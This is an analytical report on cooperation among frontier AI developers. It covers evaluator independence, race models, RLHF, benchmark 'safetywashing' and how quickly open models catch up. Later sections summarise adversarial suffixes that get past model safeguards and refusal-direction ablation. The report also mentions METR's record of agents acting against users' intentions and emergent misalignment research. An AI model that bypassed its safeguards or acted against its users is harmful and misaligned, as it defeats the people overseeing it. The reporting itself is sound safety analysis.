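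### Whether evaluators can be trusted

Companies may choose evaluators who are likely to go easy on them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially independent. Critics compare it to accounting, where auditors have had similar conflicts of interest.

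METR is less exposed to this problem. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But METR can't do much of its work unless companies give it access. The investigators noted in their report on the Hugging Face attack that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

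This dependence has not prevented METR from criticising Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was poor evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is encouraging, but a bad review of one chapter harms a company much less than a finding that it has broken a promise to its rivals.

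The game from earlier in the report shows why independence matters for cooperation. With the original payoffs, a company cooperates only if it thinks the probability that its rival is careful is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Suppose it starts at 0.5, and an evaluator then clears the rival. If the evaluator clears 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones, the probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75,

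and the company cooperates. If the evaluator is more lenient and clears 80% of careless companies, the probability rises only to about 0.53, and the company defects. A lenient evaluator can therefore leave careful companies unable to reassure one another, even if it never makes a mistake about them.

An honest evaluator may also clear a careless company because it has not seen the relevant evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the confidential evidence it received consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had a lot of control over what these contained. The main advantage of embedding evaluators with employee-like access is that they can look for things nobody has thought to show them.

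But six people can't look at everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that they will struggle just to keep up with the internal documents, and that large banks have bigger teams of examiners with decades of experience. Krell's firm sells security services, so he isn't neutral, but METR's difficulty with the Hugging Face transcripts suggests he is right about the workload.

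The public has to take much of what evaluators say on trust. After the pilot at OpenAI, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They let OpenAI redact the summary and could not independently disclose the redactions. In its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

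Anthropic's redactions also limited how much detail METR could give in a larger study in November, which was separate from the embedded team's work. METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and, he argued, could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

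McCandlish's reason is consistent with the case for secrecy. But even the headline finding may have made competitors hurry, as Bostrom's concern about openness on capabilities suggests. A report that Anthropic had kept a safety promise would not have this effect. If evaluators are supposed to help rivals cooperate, it matters whether they publish findings about a company's conduct or its progress, though the public has good reasons to want both.

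Rivals can't see the redacted evidence either, but they may have a better basis for trusting an evaluator than the public does. For a report that METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to extensive confidential information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Each company has seen how thoroughly METR investigates, and can expect it to be about as thorough elsewhere if it gets similar access. Rivals wouldn't get this reassurance from an evaluator that worked for only one company. However, working for all of them also makes an evaluator the most able to leak each company's secrets to the others, which is why Anthropic does not let METR see its architecture.

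## How much cooperating developers need to know about one another

Competing developers can learn about each other's conduct, progress or plans, and this information can have opposite effects. A developer that learns its rival has kept a safety promise has more reason to keep its own, but if it learns that the rival has almost caught up, it has more reason to hurry. How much openness is needed for cooperation therefore depends on the developers' goal and which facts would help them reach it.

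### Truces between trenches

Enemies can cooperate while telling each other very little. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes how soldiers on quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War often avoided killing one another, although their commanders wanted constant aggression. He relies on a 1980 study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who found diaries, letters and memoirs from almost every British division.

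Axelrod treats two battalions facing each other across a few hundred yards as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. At any moment, each side did better by shooting to kill, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came. But both preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, and they stayed in place long enough for each to respond to what the other did.

Early in the war, some soldiers arranged truces by shouting or signalling. Commanders easily suppressed these truces by court-martialling soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Restraint that the enemy could see lasted longer. One soldier observed that his side could easily shell the road the Germans used to bring up food, but the Germans would then do the same. In some places gunners fired at the same spot at the same time every evening, which sounded aggressive to their own headquarters and let the enemy know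 when to keep away.

The soldiers also made sure the enemy knew they could retaliate. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When one side broke the truce, the other often hit back two or three times as hard. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and those leaving explained the local understandings to those arriving.

The truces ended when commanders ordered raids on enemy trenches. A battalion could fake a patrol but not a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof. After a raid, neither side could predict what the other would do next.

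To keep a truce, each side needed to know what the other had done and whether it could hit back, but not what its war plans were, let alone how to build its guns.

On the political science website Good Authority, Andrew Gelman objects that trench warfare was not a prisoner's dilemma. Joanne Gowa had argued the same in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. If shooting mainly drew fire, a soldier was better off holding back whatever the enemy did, and he needed to know little about the enemy to do so. The truces would then be weaker evidence about AI developers, who may well gain by cutting safety work.

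AI developers also find it harder to see what their rivals are doing. A battalion knew at once when the enemy had shelled it, but if a developer skips a month of testing, outsiders may see no sign of it. The kind of reciprocity that Axelrod describes would therefore need inspectors or something similar.

### Working on something together

In "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes a more demanding kind of cooperation. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, the participants respond to one another, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Each intends that they do the activity together through individual plans that mesh, meaning that everyone can carry out their own plan without frustrating anyone else's. They also have to know these things about each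 other. Two strangers who watch each other to avoid colliding on a crowded pavement are responding to one another, but they don't intend to take a walk together.

Suppose two developers agree to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. If one plans to publish the results and the other to keep them private, their plans do not mesh, even though both sincerely want to run the tests. They can discover this only by telling each other what they intend. If one would let the other's test fail rather than answer a simple technical question, it lacks the commitment to mutual support.

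The soldiers mostly fell short of this. A battalion could keep a truce while hoping to destroy the enemy in the next offensive. But Axelrod quotes an account of German shells landing while British and German soldiers were standing in the open. A German climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". The British could not tell from the shells alone that the men opposite had not wanted them fired. Knowing the other side's intentions therefore also helps when cooperation depends on reciprocity, because it lets each side distinguish a mistake from a betrayal.

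The conditional cooperation that Askell and colleagues describe falls between these two kinds, because companies need some basis for trusting one another but don't need a joint project. Neither conditional cooperation nor joint testing requires companies to share research on how to build more powerful models, although a particular joint project might.

### A race in which ignorance is safest

Information about a rival can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI and finds that the danger tends to be greater when competitors know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

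Each of n teams has a capability, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners.

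Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

**No team knows any team's capability, including its own.** All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when

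s = µ / (e × n),

or the teams choose complete safety if this is more than 1.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x chooses

s = x / (e × (n − 1) + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful, because they are likely to win anyway and have more to lose from an accident.

**Every team knows every team's capability.** Only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, now matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile unless s is more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

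s = Δ / e,

or complete safety if this is more than 1. The closer the second team is, the more dangerous the winner's AI.

Suppose that there are two teams, that enmity is 1, and that the leader's capability is 1.5. The chance of disaster is:

| Second team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| **1.3** | 25% | 80% |
| **0.3** | 25% | 0% |

When the leader does not know how close its rival is, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 whether the rival is close or far behind. If it finds out, it abandons most of its precautions when the rival is close and can be completely safe when the rival is far behind. Public information therefore makes some races much more dangerous and others much safer.

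The overall effect depends on how likely each kind of race is. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, µ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 1, µ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
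| **Enmity 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, µ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

It is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has no special reason to take risks. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones start to neglect safety, since they have little chance of winning otherwise.

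The comparison between private and public information is less one-sided. With private information, a serious risk arises only if the winner, and therefore every other team, is weak. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ increases. With public information, a serious risk arises whenever the best two teams are close, however strong they are, and the probability of this falls only in proportion to 1/µ. So public information is more dangerous when capability matters a lot. When capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer, because a team that knows it is well behind may be content to let the leader win.

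Developers can no longer choose to know nothing about their own and one another's capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that teams were effectively ignorant of their own ability to build AI, because nobody knew how hard it was or which approach would work. Developers now test their own models constantly, and anyone can compare the ones they release. They still have to decide how much more to reveal about their unreleased models.

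Publishing capabilities might also affect enmity, which is fixed in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, or merging, and they warn in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust. If µ is 2 and enmity is 1, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. But if publishing also halved enmity, the risk would fall to 23%. The case for secrecy therefore depends on openness having little effect on enmity, and the model provides no evidence about that effect.

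### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so in a close race even a tiny cut in safety can decide the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. They consider two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a biological weapon. Capability, safety and enmity work as before, but the outcome also depends on luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

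exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m increases without limit, the higher score always wins, and the model becomes the earlier one.

Luck makes cutting corners on safety less tempting. If two states are exactly level and know it, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(m × e), capped at 1. With enmity (e) of 0.9, they choose complete safety when m is 2, a safety level of 0.37 when m is 6, and only 0.11 when m is 20.

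This changes how public information compares with private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public raises the risk only if the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6 and more dangerous after that. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer gains them much. States adjust more slowly when capabilities are private. It is still at least as safe for states not to know their own capability as to know it.

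Even in a very decisive race, making capabilities public may not add much danger. With the same values of µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. The larger differences in the table above arise when capability matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with four historical cases:

| | Rivals seemed close | One rival seemed far behind |
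|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities were private** | South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons and avoided a race | The United States raced to build long-range missiles, wrongly believing it was behind |
| **Capabilities were public** | The United States hurried to launch a satellite after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik | Most states without nuclear weapons did not try to catch up |

The missile race shows how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

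These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The authors chose them to fit the categories, and the cases differ in many ways besides information. The missile race also involved deliberate exaggeration, which is worse than silence, and its main harm was a dangerous arms build-up rather than careless engineering.

The model does suggest that disclosure can become more dangerous as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States was about to spend heavily on building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that decisiveness had increased.

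They suggest that decisiveness is low when researchers are searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Leading AI developers now seem to be mostly improving an approach they know works. By that criterion, the AI race is probably more decisive than it was when the paper appeared in 2023, which weakens the case for publishing detailed comparisons of unreleased models. But nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't use the model to determine whether the race has passed the point where publicity starts to do harm.

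### Capability and conduct

Both models vary what competitors know about one another's capabilities, but neither lets a competitor see how careful its rival is before choosing its own safety level. The models therefore give developers a reason to be wary of publishing how powerful their unreleased systems are, but no reason to hide their safety records. This fits Bostrom's distinction between the two kinds of openness.

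The 2013 model can also show why knowing about one another's conduct might help developers. Suppose two teams are exactly level and know it, and enmity is 1. In equilibrium they take no precautions, a disaster is certain, and both get 0. If both kept an agreement to be completely safe, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5.

The agreement would be hard to keep if neither team could see what the other was doing. A team that secretly reduced its safety to 0.99 would be certain to win, raising its payoff to 0.99. But if its rival could see the cut in time and reduce its own safety in response, the team could no longer count on this gain. Once both teams maintain complete safety, knowing that they are equally capable does no further harm. The danger of revealing capabilities therefore depends on whether the developers have a workable agreement about safety.

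A developer may find it difficult to show rivals how it behaves without also showing what its models can do. For example, a developer that reports how it tested a model for the ability to design weapons may disclose how much the model can do. Giving rivals only an evaluator's verdict reduces this problem.

Some commitments require information about capability by design. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay, for example, depends on whether it has a significant lead. This resembles the equilibrium with public information, in which a leader is careful when it knows it is far ahead and takes more risks when it knows it isn't, although Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safeguards in some cases. Evidence about rivals' capabilities could still make such a company either more or less cautious.

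### Races that unfold over time

Recent models clarify why developers may need to watch each other's progress. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that decide when to stop advancing. More advanced technology brings a firm more profit but raises the risk of a disaster that would harm every firm. When this risk is high enough relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

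The firms can then stop together if each can see immediately when another has stopped. If they find out late, the result is a war of attrition, with each waiting for the other to give in. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, carries on, so each would prefer to stop second. A lack of timely information about one another's conduct can therefore keep firms racing even though they would all prefer to stop.

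*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) focuses on capability. In its model, a firm's internal advances become visible to others, and begin to generate profits and risk, only when it deploys them after a delay. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat on an agreement. Suppose two developers agree to pause, and each usually takes four months to release a model after building it. One that broke the agreement on the first day might gain four months before its rival noticed.

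When developers have agreed to slow down, their capabilities are evidence of whether they are complying, since a rival that suddenly has a much better model has probably not been pausing. This may explain why recent work reaches a different conclusion from that of Armstrong and colleagues. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. Learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners in a single race without an agreement, but when firms can respond to one another, seeing a rival's progress can reassure each firm that the other is holding back.

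These models share many assumptions, including that firms face a common risk of disaster, so their results don't independently confirm one another. They also describe what calculating firms would do, which may differ from how people behave.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence about people. Its participants played a repeated game about AI development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same kind of game, describes the rules. In each round, a player develops either safely, which costs money and gains 1 unit of progress, or unsafely, which costs nothing and gains 1.5 units. Players don't know in advance how many rounds there will be. Whoever has made the most progress at the end wins a prize but may then suffer a setback, which becomes more likely with every unsafe choice the winner has made.

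Against a rival that is always safe, a player needs only one unsafe round to win. People's choices depended on their position in the race and what their rivals had done, but their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict what they chose. They chose the unsafe option less often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90%. An accompanying evolutionary model predicted that at high risk, most players would be safe only if others were.

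The experiment suggests that learning they are behind can encourage players to be reckless, and that knowing a rival has been careful can encourage restraint. But it does not show what would happen if players could see only one another's conduct, or only one another's positions. The setback also harms only the winner, so a careless player doesn't endanger its rival, as a careless AI developer might.

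### What the race models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, both analyse a single race, in which nobody can punish a rival for cutting corners or build a reputation for being careful. The soldiers in Axelrod's account relied on doing both. Real developers have some opportunity to do the same, though less if they believe one model will decide the whole race.

The two models also leave out binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to depart from the equilibrium, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say information may play a different role under such agreements, since states could make their conduct depend on what others do. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, meaning both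 sides prefer to keep it even without an outside authority. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the rivals can avoid a race depends on how far apart they are, so they would need some idea of the gap.

In this pact, the leader shares its research to compensate the other side, rather than to prove that it is behaving well, as it would in an inspection. A leading AI developer could perhaps offer a competitor money or stock instead, but the competitor may sometimes accept only technology, and cooperation would then require sharing research.

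Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that circumstances determine what each state knows, but real competitors choose what to reveal. A company might announce an impressive result to discourage a rival, or keep quiet to avoid provoking one. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles show that an announcement can backfire. To persuade a rival to stay out of a race, a developer would need to offer evidence the rival can check, and that evidence might help the rival catch up.

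In the models, however, knowing a competitor's capability never helps anyone copy it. A real demonstration can show that an approach works and attract more effort to it, which would make disclosure more dangerous than the models imply.

The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend theirs so that the loser's precautions matter too, which is closer to an industry where several companies release powerful systems. They find that the risk rises as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows, whatever the states know about one another's capabilities. Precautions slow only the state that takes them, but its rival now gets some of the benefit. Hiding capabilities does not solve this problem, and developers who want to solve it by agreement would need to know how careful the companies behind them are, as well as those ahead.

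## Whether shared research helps safety more than it speeds up rivals

Bostrom thinks developers should share safety techniques as long as doing so reveals little else. Supporters of publishing and supporters of secrecy can both accept this, but they disagree about how often the condition holds. A published safety technique may itself make models more useful, or its explanation may reveal how a developer trains its models. Rivals can use either to build stronger products.

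Bostrom also gives a reason to be wary of opening up all kinds of research together. He expects developers to share much of their safety work anyway, so a general move towards openness would mostly release other research. Suppose that developers publish 80% of their safety results and 40% of their capability results. If they published everything, the number of published safety results would rise by 25%, while the number of published capability results would rise by 150%. Safety research could then fall behind capability research. This argument doesn't count against publishing safety results alone, and it is weaker if companies also keep much of their safety work secret.

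### A safety method that improved products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. People often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do, and a system that pursues a badly specified goal may do something harmful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed letting people judge the system's behaviour instead. In one experiment, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking a person to choose the better clip from each of about 900 pairs of short videos.

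With a language model, the method works in three steps. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts such choices. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

which is 73% if A's score is higher by 1 and 88% if it is higher by 2. Finally, the language model practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

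These steps aren't specific to safety. They teach a model to decline to help with a crime if people prefer answers that decline, and to write better computer code if people prefer code that works.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) describes in detail how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, though OpenAI did not release the new models' weights. The people it hired to compare answers preferred those of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The new models also made up facts less often. Later that year OpenAI trained ChatGPT in almost the same way, and in 2023 Meta used human feedback to train the chat versions of Llama 2.

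*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two uses are hard to separate. Training a model on people's preferences may help it avoid hazardous behaviour, but it also rewards competence, because people prefer intelligent assistants.

So this method fails Bostrom's condition, at least in hindsight. It is harder to say how much publishing the method sped up the race. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training did better on a test of human preferences than many models with it, which means that much of a chatbot's appeal comes from the underlying model's ability. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to look for a similar method. Without this one, they might have released equally powerful models that were harder to control.

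### How many safety tests measure capability

One example can't show how often safety research helps make models more capable. Ren and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a larger sample by asking whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They collected 26 chat models' results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined these into one capability score for each model. They weighted the tests to capture as much as possible of the variation between models, and the resulting score captured about 71% of it. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the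 reverse of the other. These are some of the results, with higher benchmark scores always meaning greater safety:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI** | QuALITY | 89% |
| **Recognising everyday moral norms** | ETHICS | 82% |
| **Avoiding common misconceptions** | TruthfulQA | 81% |
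| **Giving answers that people prefer** | MT-Bench | 79% |
| **Avoiding social stereotypes** | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| **Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards** | TAP | −43% |
| **Not telling users what they want to hear** | Sycophancy | −67% |
| **Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons** | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, and that it was hard to predict which ones.

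A safety measure can also reward capability. For example, the Brier score is used to test whether a model's confidence is justified. It averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, only because the second is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

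These correlations show that more capable models tend to do better on certain safety tests, but Bostrom's question is whether a published safety technique helps a rival build a more capable model. The two are connected because a technique may raise a score like TruthfulQA's by making the model more knowledgeable, and a rival that copies the technique gets the same improvement. A researcher can avoid much of the problem by comparing a technique's effects on a single model. Even if a score has a low correlation with capability, a technique for improving it may have commercial use.

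Later work suggests the correlations aren't fixed. In 2024, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports almost no relationship among 21 models from 2024 and 2025 (a correlation of 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1) and a modest positive correlation of 0.34 in an expanded set of 41. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

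The same audit found that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them. Publishing safety techniques could help a lot if the developers of the less safe models lack them, but would achieve little if those developers know what to do and don't want to spend the money.

### How far open models trail

Measurements of how quickly other developers match the leaders are more precise. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated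 score had to be strictly higher than that of the closed model it was catching up with.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the hacking ability of open-weight models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after Opus 4.5, matched it on the short tasks but did worse in the simulated attack.

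Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives some later estimates, which the table includes:

| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two Chinese models in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
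| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag in general capability may be longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Open models may also catch up more slowly on some capabilities than on others. A July 2026 assessment by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the new Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models.

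### Why a short lag doesn't show that publication caused it

A developer can catch up without reading anything its rivals publish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with little computing power can do so: inventing better methods itself, reproducing its rivals' methods, or training its models on answers from its rivals' models. Reproducing a method doesn't require a paper, because researchers gossip and outsiders can work backwards from whatever is public. A product's existence can also help by showing that something is possible.

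How quickly rivals catch up also depends on computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, partly because leading companies can copy from the others too. So if the lag stays at a few months, the reason might be that ideas are spreading, that the followers are inventive, or that everyone's computing power is growing at a similar rate.

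Some secret advances have spread much faster than others. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, developers of open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. The first highly capable open model of this kind, DeepSeek's R1, arrived four months later. OpenAI had published little about how it trained either model, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference.

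SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a recurring cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. If so, publishing a method saves rivals at most the time they would have needed to work it out themselves, which was about four months for o1. A few months may still matter a great deal to a leader that needs time for final safety work.

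### What others reproduced from DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. This makes R1 a better test of what publication adds, although the paper's effect is hard to separate from that of the weights.

The central idea was to train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward, r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

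(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, 4 of which are correct, and correct answers earn 1 while others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model learns to reason more like it did in its correct answers. DeepSeek reported that this kind of training improved an early version called R1-Zero from 15.6% to 71% on competition mathematics problems.

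Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced the basic effect in a project called TinyZero, though this was far from reproducing R1 itself. Their small model learned to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle, and they said the computing cost less than $30.

Reproducing the full results took more work. In *DAPO* (March 2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published method to a larger model and scored only 30% on the competition problems, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported with the same starting model. The team concluded that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. It worked out several improvements, reached 50% with half as many training steps, and published its own code and data. DeepSeek's paper was still a very useful start, since others overtook one of its results within two months.

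R1's answers were also valuable, and DeepSeek used them to train smaller models that Alibaba had released. In Epoch AI's comparison, one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a standard mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1, while one with only 1.5 billion scored 83.9%. The smallest model did much worse on harder competition problems, scoring 28.9% against R1's 79.8%. Closed models can be copied this way too, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of training on Claude's answers.

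R1 may also have influenced other Chinese developers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that some began building their own large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to get close to the best open models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a motive. These companies could use R1's method and weights, but its success also encouraged them, and nobody has separated the two effects.

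### Safety research that needed open models

Openness has also helped outsiders learn about safety. *Safetywashing* depended on models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, whose developers had released the weights. Ren and colleagues could estimate the computing power used to train 21 of the 26 models they studied, often by multiplying the number of parameters by the amount of training text and by six. They could not have made this calculation for models whose developers keep both numbers secret.

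Some research needs the weights because it examines or changes what happens inside a model. AISI says this applies to some of its own work. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), researchers used the weights of open models to calculate which changes to a request would make the models more likely to comply with it. This let them find strings of apparent nonsense that often got past the safeguards when added to a harmful request. Many of these strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, so the developers of those models learned of a weakness that outsiders had found by studying other companies' models.

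*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) helps explain why such safeguards are fragile. It found that in each of 13 open chat models, a single pattern of internal activity controlled whether the model refused a request. Suppressing the pattern made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Both discoveries warned developers but also gave attackers tools. Neither helps a rival much in building a more capable model, so someone mainly worried about a race has less reason to object to them than someone mainly worried about misuse.

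Outsiders can do some safety research without a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used OpenAI's paid service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model sometimes gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The paper also reports a weaker effect in open models. Companies could support more of this work by giving outside researchers controlled access, but the companies would then decide who gets access and what those researchers may study.

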